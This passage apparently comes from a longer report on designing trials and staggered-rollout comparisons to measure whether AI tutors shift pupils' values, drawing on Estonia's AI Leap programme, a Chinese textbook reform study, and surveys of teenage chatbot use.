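Unlike those experiments, a trial could randomly assign pupils to have an AI tutor or go without one for a year or more, then ask both groups about their values long after the novelty has worn off. Suppose Leena's country runs such a trial. In September, it gives the tutor to half of its upper secondary schools, chosen by lottery, while teachers in the other half keep commenting on essays as before.

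### Pupils, classes or schools

Randomising whole schools, rather than pupils or classes, keeps the tutored and control groups furthest apart. If researchers randomise individual pupils, a pupil with the tutor can show its comments to a classmate without it, and the two may argue at lunch about whatever the tutor asked. Their teacher may also change the assignments for everyone. Some of the tutor's influence then reaches the control group, and comparing the two groups misses it. Randomising classes helps only partly, since pupils have friends in other classes and teachers teach several classes.

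At the other extreme, researchers can randomise single sessions. The LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi did this in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. They first randomly assigned each pupil to pre-written hints or chat tutoring. For each session in the tutoring group, the platform then picked at random between a human tutor and an AI model, with a human tutor checking every AI message before it was sent. Pupils answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2 per cent of the time after AI sessions and 60.7 per cent after human ones, though the data are also compatible with a small disadvantage for the AI. This design suits maths because researchers can check what a pupil knows right after each session. It would not suit values, because researchers could not tell which kind of tutor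 had caused a change in a pupil's values by the end of the year if the pupil had had both.

### How many schools it takes

Pupils at the same school resemble one another. They share teachers, a neighbourhood and often their parents' politics, so 130 pupils from one school tell us less than 130 pupils from 130 schools. Let $r$ be the share of the variation in a value that lies between schools. If $n$ pupils answer in each school and we measure the value in SD, the schools' averages have a variance of $r + (1-r)/n$. With $J$ schools split equally, the variance of the difference between the two groups is $4/J$ times that, and the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect is

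$$2.8 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{J}\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)}.$$

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, the estimate will pass it 80 per cent of the time.

Estonia's programme covers about 20,000 pupils in 154 schools, or about 130 per school. If $r$ is 0.05, a trial that split these schools equally could detect an effect of about 0.11 SD. Surveying more pupils in each school would lower this only to 0.10 SD, even if the number of pupils were unlimited. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would require about 720 schools, but Estonia has only 156 upper secondary schools (Visak, 2026, *TI-hüpe programm 2025/26*).

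The answer depends heavily on $r$:

| Share of variation between schools ($r$) | Smallest detectable effect with 154 schools | Schools needed to detect 0.05 SD |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.06 SD | 220 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 SD | 720 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 SD | 1,340 |

The 0.05 is an illustration, but researchers do use that figure. Bartos (2026), in *Harnessing AI to Spark Curiosity*, registered a trial with 3,600 pupils in 124 Czech and Slovak schools. The trial can detect an effect on curiosity of 0.14 SD if $r$ is 0.05, or 0.18 SD if $r$ is 0.10, and our formula gives the same two numbers. Values may differ between schools more or less than curiosity does. For civic attitudes, $r$ probably depends on the question, since schools that select by religion or language may differ widely on some questions and hardly at all on others. The international civic study ICCS samples pupils by school, so researchers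 could use its data to estimate $r$ for each question before deciding how many schools to recruit.

A survey before the lottery also lets the trial detect smaller effects. Suppose schools' earlier averages predict half of the variation between schools, and pupils' earlier answers predict 40 per cent of the variation within them. The smallest detectable effect in Estonia then falls from 0.11 to about 0.08 SD, and detecting 0.05 SD takes about 370 schools.

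A lottery between pupils needs far fewer people than a lottery between schools, because both groups come from the same schools. With 20,000 pupils, it could detect an effect of about 0.04 SD. If the tutor's true effect is 0.1 SD and the influence of classmates hides half of it, the pupil lottery would still detect the remaining 0.05 SD about 94 times in 100, while the school lottery would detect the full 0.1 SD only about 74 times in 100. The pupil lottery may therefore be better for detecting whether the tutor has any effect, though it would understate the effect's size. Researchers could combine the two by drawing lots between schools and then between pupils in the winning schools. Comparing the pupils who lose in those schools with pupils in the control schools would show how much the tutor affects pupils who don't have it.

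Even 0.05 SD may be too optimistic. Before publishing *Kokeile, mittaa, arvioi* (2026), the Finnish economic research institute VATT asked experts to predict how a trial of two-year preschool would affect reading and arithmetic. Every group of experts overestimated the effects at least threefold, and none foresaw that they would vanish by first grade. If our guess for the tutor is also three times too high, detecting the true effect would take about 6,500 schools.

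### What the control schools get, and for how long

If the control schools get nothing new, a difference in values could come from the tutor's comments or from spending more time on moral essays. Azmat and Lobut (2025), in *The effect of AI-enhanced instruction on students’ learning*, avoid this problem in a French trial with about 300 schools. All the schools get the same app and exercises, but teachers choose the exercises in the control schools and an algorithm chooses them in the others. Azmat and Lobut expect this to keep schools from dropping out and to separate the effect of the AI from that of extra practice. The idea also applies to AI tutoring in our sense, though their algorithm only selects exercises and doesn't converse with anyone. Leena's control schools could set the same weekly essay on the same platform and have teachers write the comments.

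In the Czech and Slovak trial, half the schools got the AI tool in February or March 2026, and the rest were to get it in September, after the final survey in June. This probably makes recruitment easier, because no school has to go without the tool permanently. But pupils in the first group used it for only about three months before that survey, and once the second group starts, there is no untreated group left for a later comparison. Researchers could measure effects in the Indian gender trial two years after its lessons ended because the control schools never got the programme. A trial of value change would need control schools to wait several years, which is a lot to ask when the government is offering the tutor free.

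Researchers would survey pupils' values before the lottery, at the end of each school year, and again some months after pupils stop using the tutor, to see which changes fade. They should survey both groups in the same weeks, and away from the tutor. Stanford SCALE, a research initiative that keeps a running list of education trials, summarises one in which students with ChatGPT scored 89 per cent on a coding task, against 69 per cent for those without it, but did worse on a recall quiz straight afterwards, with 41 per cent against 53.

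### Pupils who go missing

The lottery makes the groups comparable only if roughly the same kinds of pupils in each group answer the final survey. Suppose a tenth of the pupils in the tutor schools skip it, and they are half an SD more independent-minded than those who answer. The average among those who answer is 0.05 SD too low, enough to cancel the effect we are looking for.

Researchers can compare the missing pupils' earlier answers with everyone else's, but the tutor may have changed some of the missing pupils since then. A more cautious method is to calculate how far the missing answers could shift the result. If 90 per cent of pupils answer in the control schools and 81 per cent in the tutor schools, researchers calculate the effect without the highest tenth of the control group's answers, then again without the lowest tenth instead. This assumes that the tutor puts some pupils off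 answering and encourages none. If answers follow a bell curve, the two results are almost 0.4 SD apart. Dropping only 2 per cent would still leave them 0.1 SD apart. A few more visits to find absent pupils may therefore help more than a bigger sample.

### The offer and its use

Some pupils will answer the survey but ignore the tutor. Jonas, who is in Leena's class, tries it once in September and never opens it again. Researchers still count him in the tutor group, because the control schools contain pupils just like him and nobody can tell which ones they are. If researchers removed him, they couldn't remove his counterparts, and the groups would no longer match. The comparison therefore measures the effect of offering the tutor, known as the intention-to-treat effect, as in the German mentoring trial.

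OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a trial that reports intention-to-treat effects. Over 300 college students prepared for exams either with ChatGPT's study mode, which guides people through a problem, or with ordinary online resources and no AI. Students given study mode scored about 15 per cent higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience the difference could have been due to chance, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. An intention-to-treat effect includes the impact of such problems, which is appropriate if a ministry wants to know what will happen when it hands out accounts.

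Low use makes the effect harder to detect. Visak reports that in Estonia, 12,417 of the 19,674 pupils invited had opened an account by May 2026, and 5,705 (29 per cent of those invited) used it that month. If the app moved the values of those 5,705 pupils by 0.1 SD and did not affect anyone else's, the intention-to-treat effect would be 0.029 SD, and our trial would need more than 2,100 schools to detect it.

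Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in use between the groups, here 0.29, recovers the 0.1 SD effect on pupils who use the app because they were offered it. This assumes that the offer has no effect on pupils who ignore it, an assumption that fails if their friends influence them. This calculation doesn't make the trial more sensitive. With 154 schools, the smallest detectable effect on users would be about 0.37 SD, twice the effect of the Indian programme.

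Comparing heavy users with light ones would not reliably isolate the effect of AI tutoring, because the two groups may already differ. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports gains of about 0.3 SD after a six-week AI programme in Nigeria, and pupils who attended on more days learned more. The extra days may well have helped, but pupils who attend more often may also be keener. In Estonia, keen and patient pupils may be the ones who keep using the app. In a small survey of 182 pupils, it got an average satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5, and the main complaint was that it asks too many questions. According to Kuulutaja, Jaan Aru, who heads the Estonian programme's impact study, thinks that tools which guide pupils step by step support learning better but that pupils may not prefer them.

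Other places have the same problem as Estonia. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports a study, cited in a Stanford brief, in which between 40 and 47 per cent of students left to work alone never used their AI platform. To deal with this, the Czech and Slovak trial requires teachers by contract to use the tool in class for between 15 and 60 minutes a week, and the organisers monitor whether they do.

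### The Estonian trial

The University of Tartu, with Stanford University and OpenAI, is already running a trial in Estonia on the scale considered here. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes it as a 12-month randomised trial of roughly 20,000 upper secondary students. Visak's slides put the study at over 9,000 pupils, so the larger number may be everyone with access. If the 9,000 came from all 154 schools and half of those schools served as controls, the smallest detectable effect would rise only from 0.11 to 0.12 SD.

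It is less clear who the controls are. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that the app opened to all pupils in the participating schools in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week. Apolitical, OpenAI and Visak all leave out how the researchers assigned pupils and what the comparison group gets. The trial might compare two versions of the app, or pupils who got it at different times. If it compares two versions with the same slant, it could find no difference between the groups even if both versions had changed pupils' values.

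Its outcomes are about learning. Apolitical lists standardised tests, pupils' chat logs, and changes in motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. Visak (2025) lists the programme's intended effects on pupils as subject knowledge, learning skills, AI literacy and fewer dropouts.

Yet the programme's own risk assessment lists "value drift" among 12 risks. AI Leap uses the term more narrowly than we do, to mean the danger that an app controlled by a foreign company will convey values that conflict with the Estonian state's. Sutrop, the assessment's lead author, argues in *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* that the app has implications for Estonia's system of values. Jezierski, who runs the student programme, wants an assessment that goes well beyond learning outcomes (*Students expect clear rules for using AI*). None of the outcomes on Apolitical's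 list would show whether value drift had occurred.

The first-year figures that Apolitical could report cover take-up, not learning. In June 2026, Aru expected the final analysis by the end of the year, according to ERR's *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential*. Visak's timetable puts interim results in the 2026/27 school year and the full impact study in 2027/28.

### When the product gives the test

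OpenAI developed its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and Stanford, and is now validating it in Estonia. The suite includes instructions that make the model behave more like a teacher. Automatic classifiers pick out "learning moments" in pupils' conversations, and other programs grade those moments and track how each pupil's conversations change over time. Pupils also take established tests of skills such as critical thinking, creativity and memory before, during and after they have access to the model.

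Those tests reach pupils through ChatGPT, so the product under study also administers the test. This may matter little for a memory test, where an answer is right or wrong, but it matters more for values, because after a year of comments Leena knows which answers her tutor seems to favour. Pupils without the app would have to take the test elsewhere or use the system for the first time on the day of the test.

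The grades based on conversations exist only for pupils who converse with the app, so they can't be used to calculate an intention-to-treat effect in a month when 29 per cent of pupils use it. They also don't measure values. The suite's "autonomous motivation" means how far a pupil, rather than the model, steers her own studying, which is different from Schwartz's self-direction despite the similar name. OpenAI says that partners can add exam scores, classroom observations and attendance records, so there is no obvious obstacle to adding a paper values questionnaire.

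### What other trials measure

No trial in the table lists broad values among its outcomes.

| Trial | Who takes part | What it compares | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian trial (Apolitical) | Upper secondary pupils | Not specified | Learning, motivation, persistence, self-regulation |
| OpenAI | Over 300 college students | Two versions of study mode; online resources without AI | Exam scores |
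| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | 165 pupils in 5 UK schools | Hints; human tutors; AI under human supervision | Maths answers |
| Azmat and Lobut | 21,000–28,000 pupils in about 300 French schools | App without AI; with AI; with AI and a collaboration tool | French, maths, collaboration, belief in one's own abilities |
| Bartos | 3,600 pupils in 124 Czech and Slovak schools | AI tool now; AI tool later | Curiosity, test scores, well-being, aspirations |

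Curiosity comes closest, since someone who cares about independent thought probably likes to find things out. The Czech and Slovak team measures it by observing how much work pupils will do to satisfy their curiosity, rather than relying on what they say about themselves, and this approach would also suit values.

Meltzer's *AI tools might help teachers. Students?* reports on a Stanford review of 52 studies, all randomised or using another design that gives strong causal evidence. The findings it describes concern learning, motivation and teachers' work. Students who used AI to produce essays or solve problems tended to do worse later without it, while results were mixed when they used it for explanations and practice. Few of the studies came from American schools, and many participants were college students.

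### Adding questions about values

The cheapest way to learn about values would be to add a questionnaire to a trial that is happening anyway. The 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire would fit easily into a lesson. Asking only the items on independence and obedience would take less time, but researchers need the other items to calculate centred scores. If there is time, a dictator game would help check the answers.

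Consent is a harder problem. In the Czech and Slovak trial, schools had to obtain parents' consent and complete the first survey before the lottery. That order keeps the comparison fair, because parents can't refuse on learning which group their child is in, but the families who refuse are still missing from the result. In the school described earlier, the tutor made most pupils more independent but had the opposite effect on those whose parents insisted on obedience. If exactly those parents refused, the trial would measure an effect of 0.1 SD when the true average was 0.04, and it would miss the backlash.

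Parents also need to know what they are agreeing to, but pupils who know that a study is about whether AI makes them more independent may adjust their answers to fit. When recruiting schools, the Czech and Slovak organisers offered an AI tool and a method for developing "soft skills" and mentioned the tests and surveys, but did not disclose the study's exact purpose. Researchers studying values could say that they will ask pupils what matters to them in life, show parents the questions, and withhold only which answers they expect to change.

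The law treats some of these questions as sensitive. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation puts political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs in a special category of data, which organisations may process only on particular grounds, such as explicit consent or research with legal safeguards. In the United States, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment requires written parental consent before pupils can be required to answer questions about their political or religious beliefs in a survey funded by the Department of Education. Lawyers would need to judge whether a conformity score reveals a "philosophical belief", but one item in the 21-item questionnaire mentions customs handed down by a person's religion or family. Dropping that item might simplify approval but would make the scores harder to compare with earlier surveys.

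Full anonymity would avoid many of these rules, but then researchers couldn't link a pupil's September and June answers. They would need a code for each pupil, and someone other than the school or the tutor's supplier should keep the list of names. Chat logs need the same care, since a pupil may mention her faith or political party in an essay even if no survey question covers them. The Czech and Slovak researchers receive message counts and time spent, but not the conversations. Those data are enough to measure how much each pupil used the tool.

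Estonia's first-year pupils got the app before anyone had publicly announced plans to measure their values. A values survey at the end of the trial could still work without an earlier one if the groups assigned by lottery remain intact, but it would be less precise. Younger pupils offer a better chance because researchers still have time to survey their values before the app arrives. AI Leap is waiting for an impact study before it approaches primary schools, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*.

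## What can a staggered introduction of AI tutoring reveal?

A government that won't assign AI tutoring by lottery may still introduce it in some places before others, which lets researchers compare them. Suppose Leena's country gives the tutor to schools in the North in 2027 and leaves the South until later. Researchers survey fifteen-year-olds in both regions in 2026 and again in 2028, on an independence scale from 0 to 100. The average score rises from 50 to 56 in the North and from 48 to 50 in the South.

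The North's rise of 6 points overstates the tutor's effect if scores were rising anyway, as they were in the South. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

$$(56 - 50) - (50 - 48) = 4.$$

The comparison assumes that, without the tutor, the North would also have gained 2 points and reached 52. This assumption, called parallel trends, can hold even though the North started 2 points higher. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call it "fundamentally untestable", because nobody can observe the North of 2028 without the tutor.

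Earlier cohorts can help show whether the two regions were already changing at different rates before the tutor arrived. If fifteen-year-olds in 2022, 2024 and 2026 scored 46, 48 and 50 in the North and 44, 46 and 48 in the South, scores were rising at the same rate in both regions. But if the North's scores were 42, 46 and 50, it was already gaining 2 points more than the South between surveys. Had that continued, it would explain half of the estimated effect.

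Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems. Roth (2020), in *Pre-test with Caution*, shows that when trends differ, estimates that pass can be more biased than untested ones. Suppose the North was gaining on the South, but by chance its 2026 sample came out a point too low. The earlier gain then looks smaller, so the regions are more likely to pass, and the rise from 2026 to 2028 looks a point too large. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog points out that additional earlier surveys help because they give a difference in trends more time to show up.

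Researchers can also drop the assumption that the trends were exactly parallel. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) limits how far the trends may diverge after the programme starts, based on how far they diverged before. Suppose the gap between North and South had never changed by more than 1 point from one survey to the next. If, without the tutor, it would also have changed by at most 1 point between 2026 and 2028, the tutor's effect lies between 3 and 5 points, before allowing for sampling error. The trends would have had to diverge four times as much as they ever had between surveys to account for the whole effect. By the next survey they could have diverged by 2 points, so the range widens the longer researchers wait, which is a problem for anyone studying values.

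### New textbooks in China

Two regions are too few for much confidence, since a political scandal in one of them could produce the same 4 points. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) covers 29 provinces. Between 2004 and 2010, every Chinese province except Shanghai introduced new upper secondary textbooks, in different years. Only pupils starting upper secondary school got the new books. Pupils a year ahead kept the old ones, so pupils one year apart could be taught different politics for three years. The university entrance exam tested each group on the material it had studied.

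The government had said it wanted to shape pupils' views. The new politics books had sections on the rule of law as the source of the government's authority and on "orderly and disorderly political participation". They also praised state-owned companies as the backbone of the economy. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones.

In spring 2013, the researchers emailed every undergraduate at Peking University, and nearly 2,000 completed an online survey. They had started upper secondary school between 2006 and 2009. In 13 of the provinces, those years included both pupils with the old books and pupils with the new ones. For student $i$ from province $p$, who started in year $c$, the researchers estimated

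$$y_{icp} = \gamma_c + \delta_p + \beta\,\text{New}_{cp} + \varepsilon_{icp}.$$

Here $y$ is an answer or an index of several answers, and New is 1 if that province had switched to the new books for that year's entrants. The province term $\delta_p$ removes lasting differences between provinces, such as wealth. The cohort term $\gamma_c$ removes nationwide differences between one year's entrants and the next. With both removed, $\beta$ is the effect of the new books.

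This design needed only one survey. Nobody had measured these students' views before the reform, but older students from the same province, who had used the old books, could serve as a baseline. The cohort term also absorbs differences in age, provided that a year of age matters equally everywhere, which removes much of the age-period-cohort problem. But it also absorbs anything the reform changed in all provinces at once, so $\beta$ would not include any shift in the national debate that the new books caused.

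Students who had used the new books differed by about 0.1 to 0.2 SD from those who had not in their views on governance, political institutions and markets. They trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They saw China as more democratic but were more sceptical of unconstrained democracy and of free markets. These effects are about as large as that of the Indian gender programme, which involved only 20 hours of discussion rather than three years of compulsory, examined lessons.

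The new books did not have every effect the government wanted. The researchers found no significant effect on national or ethnic identity. Attitudes to environmental protection moved against the government's aim, though not significantly, perhaps because students thought protecting the environment would slow economic growth. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks or bonds, but their political activity and cooperation with ethnic minority students did not differ significantly from those of other students.

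### How well the Chinese result holds up

To check that students had used the books the official dates implied, the researchers showed them pictures of the covers, and about 94 per cent picked the predicted one. The change came with the first cohort to use the new books. Students who entered two or more years before the switch almost never differed significantly from the last cohort with the old books, so there was little sign of an earlier trend.

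Provinces switched when they had trained their teachers and prepared extra materials, so the dates weren't random, and richer provinces tended to go first. This could bias the results if views were changing faster in rich provinces for other reasons. The results hardly changed when the researchers let each cohort's answers depend on the province's income in 2003, or allowed every province its own straight-line trend across cohorts.

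The study also shuffled the real starting dates among provinces at random 10,000 times and re-estimated the effect each time. If the shuffled dates often produced effects as large as the real dates did, the finding could easily be luck. This test led to much the same conclusions as the ordinary significance tests.

The new cohorts' trust in banks, foreign investors, non-governmental organisations and people in general was no higher, which counts against another explanation, that they had become more trusting overall. A study of Leena's tutor could run a similar check by asking about something the tutor's comments never touch. That question should come from outside the values questionnaire, because the questionnaire's centred scores depend on one another.

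Students' answers about trust in local government suggest that they weren't repeating what their exams had taught them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 with both the old and the new books, but the share answering 4 was nearly 12 percentage points higher with the new ones. We would expect students reciting a correct answer to bunch around it, but these students didn't.

The weakest part of the study is the sample, because only 18.6 per cent of the university's undergraduates took part. A year later, a team took paper questionnaires round the dormitories and got answers from 347 of 446 students who had ignored the first survey. The effects were in the same direction as in the first survey on 8 of 12 indices, but if the directions were random, at least 8 would match about one time in five. The effects on governance and markets were also similar in size, which is more reassuring.

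Peking University students are unusual as well. The textbooks may have influenced them more than other pupils, because they had mastered the books well enough to get into one of China's best universities, or less, because they have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government. Cantoni and colleagues lean towards the second view, but a survey of one university can't show which is right. In a VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the study, they estimated that the textbooks' effect on seeing China as democratic was about 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for having parents in the Communist Party. So the books may have mattered more than some differences between families, at least on a subject the books covered directly.

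In our terms these are attitudes, and the study can't show whether students' broader priorities changed. It does show that the changes lasted beyond the exam, because the students had left school one to four years earlier and the differences weren't confined to the youngest.

### When the effect grows

Econometricians have since found a flaw in regressions like this one. Suppose nothing would have changed in another pair of regions without the tutor. One region gets the tutor after the first survey, and the tutor's effect grows from 1 point in the second survey to 3 points in the third. The other region gets it after the second survey, and its effect there is 1 point in the third.

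| Effect of the tutor (points) | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early region | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Late region | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between the first two surveys, the comparison works. The early region gains 1 point, the late region gains nothing, and the estimate is 1. Between the second and third surveys, the late region gains 1 point while the early region gains 2 more. Using the early region as the control gives

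$$(1 - 0) - (3 - 1) = -1.$$

The comparison makes the tutor appear to lower independence in a region where the tutor raised it. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) calls this a forbidden comparison, because the supposed control group already has the treatment in both periods. The usual regression, which has terms for place and time, automatically includes such comparisons. In this example it averages 1 and −1, so the estimated effect is zero. The true average, over the three cases in which a region had the tutor, is about 1.7.

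Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each starting date $g$ and each later date $t$:

$$\text{ATT}(g,t) = E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{started at } g] - E[Y_t - Y_{g-1} \mid \text{no tutor by } t].$$

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. The formula takes the change since the last survey before a region got the tutor and subtracts the change over the same period in places that still don't have it. If the example also includes a third region that never gets the tutor and whose scores stay flat, the method recovers the correct effects, which are 1 and 3 for the early region and 1 for the late one. The usual regression would give a single estimate of 1. Researchers can then average the separate effects in whatever way answers their question.

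*Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Sun and Abraham, 2018) also starts with separate effects for each starting date. It then averages them by time since the start, weighting each group by its share of the sample. In our example, if the regions are equally large, the average effect is 1 at the first survey after the tutor arrives and 3 at the next. This summary is probably more useful for studying values, since we want to know whether the effect builds up or fades.

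Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, examined how often the flaw matters in practice by using AI agents to re-run 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching to one of the newer methods reversed the sign of the estimate in 12 to 15 per cent of comparisons, but much of this was noise. He puts the chance that the old regression gives a significant result with the wrong sign at between 0.7 and 2.4 per cent. The newer methods were also less precise. Standard errors were 40 per cent larger on average with Callaway and Sant'Anna's approach, and 9 per cent larger with one that predicts what each treated place would have scored without the treatment.

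The flaw probably did little harm in the Chinese study, where the effect was about the same for every cohort that used the new books. The results were also very similar when the researchers kept only the last cohort with the old books and the first with the new ones. But every cohort that used the new books had read the same ones for three years. Later cohorts may have an AI tutor for longer, their teachers will have more practice with it, and the tutor will change. An effect on values could easily grow, so researchers should plan to use the newer methods from the start.

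All of these methods need places that don't yet have the tutor. In the two-region example, no method can recover the early region's effect of 3, because by then the late region has the tutor too. If a change in values takes five years to develop and the last region joins after two, the rollout can reveal only the beginning of that change.

### Where AI tutors arrive at different times

Estonia's rollout was barely staggered. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research (2025) planned from the start to include all general schools with grades 10 and 11, so researchers have no late regions to compare with early ones. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the programme covered the whole country rather than a few volunteer schools so that every pupil would have the same access.

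The date pupils get an AI tutor can differ from the announced one. In March 2025, Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025) reported that pupils would get access on 1 September. Teachers got ChatGPT and Gemini that August, but schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching until an amendment in December. Pupils got their app in late January 2026, though about 900 had tested it in the autumn. A researcher who relied on the announced date and surveyed pupils in December would have counted about 20,000 of them as having the tutor. If the tutor had raised those 900 pupils' average score by 0.1 SD, the average for all 20,000 would have risen by less than 0.005 SD.

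The teachers' head start causes the opposite problem. By December, 59 per cent of them had activated their accounts, and some may have begun to set different essays. A survey of pupils that month would have been too late to provide a clean baseline for the whole programme, though it could still have provided one for the app alone.

Vocational schools are the obvious comparison group because they joined only in the 2026/27 school year, though this leaves just one spring term in which upper secondary pupils had the app and vocational pupils didn't. In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Visak says upper secondary schools went first because their flexible curriculum made it easier to test and revise the programme. In Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), he says he knows of no vocational school that hasn't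 asked to join. So differences in enthusiasm may not matter much, but pupils on the two tracks are preparing for different lives, and their values could well change differently between sixteen and eighteen. Only surveys of earlier cohorts on both tracks could show whether they usually do.

Other national programmes are harder to assess. OpenAI describes a deployment across all 20 regions of Kazakhstan but doesn't say when each region joined, so we can't tell whether they joined one by one over several years, which would be ideal. OpenAI's figures also concern teachers, 44,000 of whom sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, and teachers can plan lessons with ChatGPT without giving their pupils an AI tutor. OpenAI gives no dates for particular places in Jordan either. Singapore's education ministry has been exploring several tools from different partners, so there may be no single starting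 date.

The cleanest staggering in the table is in the Czech and Slovak trial described earlier, because a lottery set the dates.

| Introduction | Known dates? | Values measured beforehand? | Who went first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese textbooks | Yes, by province and entry year | No, but older cohorts stood in | Provinces that were ready, often richer ones |
| Estonia | Yes, by type of school | No plan announced before pupils got the app | Schools with a flexible curriculum |
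| Kazakhstan | None by region in OpenAI's account | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Jordan | None by region in OpenAI's account | None mentioned | Not stated |
| Czech and Slovak trial | Yes, by school | Curiosity and aspirations, not broad values | Chosen by lottery |

A ministry could do better at little cost by introducing AI tutoring region by region over four or five years, publishing the dates, and surveying two or three cohorts before the first region starts. It would ideally draw lots for the order. If it can't, ordering regions by an administrative criterion unrelated to pupils, such as when their existing software contracts expire, is better than letting the keenest regions go first.

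If Estonia extends its programme to younger pupils, it could still stagger the introduction by adding their schools over several years. Its tender for a new platform, which runs to August 2028, includes no licences for lower secondary pupils, ERR News reports.

### Why an AI tutor arrives less sharply than a textbook

In a Chinese province, one cohort had no lessons from the new books and the next had three years of them. Estonia's pupils got their app partway through a school year. Those who entered upper secondary school in 2023 finished without it. If the programme continues, the 2024 entrants will have had it for one and a half school years, the 2025 entrants for two and a half, and the 2026 entrants for three. An effect that depends on time with the tutor would therefore build up over several cohorts, making it harder to distinguish from an unrelated gradual trend.

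Chinese pupils also had to study their books for the exam, but nobody has to use the Estonian app. Low use shrinks the average effect in a staggered introduction, just as it does in a trial.

Unlike a printed book, an AI tutor can also change during the study. Apolitical reports that the Estonian team continuously tests the app against 19 criteria for good tutoring and adjusts it when it falls short. The agreement with OpenAI expires in February 2027, and the next supplier may use a different model. Pupils who used the tutor a year apart may therefore have used versions with different value profiles, so researchers should record the date of every major change of model or instructions. A change of supplier might shift pupils' values in a new direction, but every Estonian school would switch at once, so researchers would again have no late group for comparison.

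Pupils also don't all get the same content on the same day. Visak told GovInsider that pupils use AI tools like "diaries", mixing schoolwork with personal topics. One pupil may spend the year working on quadratic equations while another writes about her quarrels with her parents. Finding out what each pupil discussed is harder than finding out which textbook they used, for which it was enough to show them the cover. Teachers can't read these conversations without the pupil's explicit consent, because Estonian law treats them as private correspondence, and Visak describes a growing debate about whether researchers may ethically use them.

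The Chinese researchers could also assume that pupils with the old books had little reason to read the new ones, which weren't on their exam. It is harder to assume that pupils still waiting for an AI tutor aren't already using AI. Many Estonian pupils used commercial chatbots for schoolwork before the app arrived, and so can pupils in the South of Leena's country, whose schools won't get the tutor for years.

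## What happens to the control group when pupils use AI outside school?

Aino is fifteen and lives in the South of Leena's country, where schools don't have the AI tutor yet. In a comparison of the two regions, she belongs to the control group, and her teacher still comments on her essays. But the evening before she hands one in, she pastes it into ChatGPT and asks what to improve. Researchers call this contamination, because the control group gets some of the AI help whose effect they are trying to measure.

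KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a real pupil who does much the same. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, runs her essays through Grammarly or ChatGPT to have them "graded, so to speak", then edits them. In a trial of Leena's tutor, Craig could be in the control group and still get AI feedback on every essay.

### How many young people use chatbots

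In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked American teenagers in autumn 2025 what they use chatbots for. Over half had used them for schoolwork, but far fewer for company or comfort. In *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support*, Chatterjee (2026) reports on a newer survey by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, which found that about as many young people use chatbots when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed as for schoolwork. Common Sense Media (2026), which campaigns for children's safety online, also found a lot of personal use.

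In Britain, the figures for children come from *Children's Online Experiences* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom. Those for undergraduates come from a survey by the think tank HEPI, which Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) describe in *New HEPI and Kortext Report*. Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now "near universal" amongst students* gives the survey's figure for companionship. LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) summarises a survey of more than 25,000 children in 17 European countries. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 15,631 pupils in Estonia, taken before the national programme began.

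| Source | Who | Any AI use | Schoolwork | Company, feelings or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17 | 64% | 54% | 16% for casual conversation, 12% for emotional support or advice |
| Chatterjee and KJZZ, on the JED survey | US, 9–17 | 90% | 58% | A similar share when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed |
| Common Sense Media | US, 9–17 | 86% | Over 80% of users | Over a third of users, about feelings or personal problems |
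| Ofcom | UK, 8–17 | 56% (66% at 16–17) | – | 11% of users, as someone to talk to or a friend |
| Stephenson and Armstrong; Durham University | UK undergraduates | 95% | 94%, for assessed work | 15% |
| LSE | Europe, 9–16 | About 70% | – | A smaller group |
| *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* | Estonia, grades 6–9 and 10–12 | – | 74% and 90% | – |

Apolitical reports a wider range for Estonia, with 64 to 90 per cent of pupils using commercial tools for schoolwork, but doesn't give a source for the lower figure.

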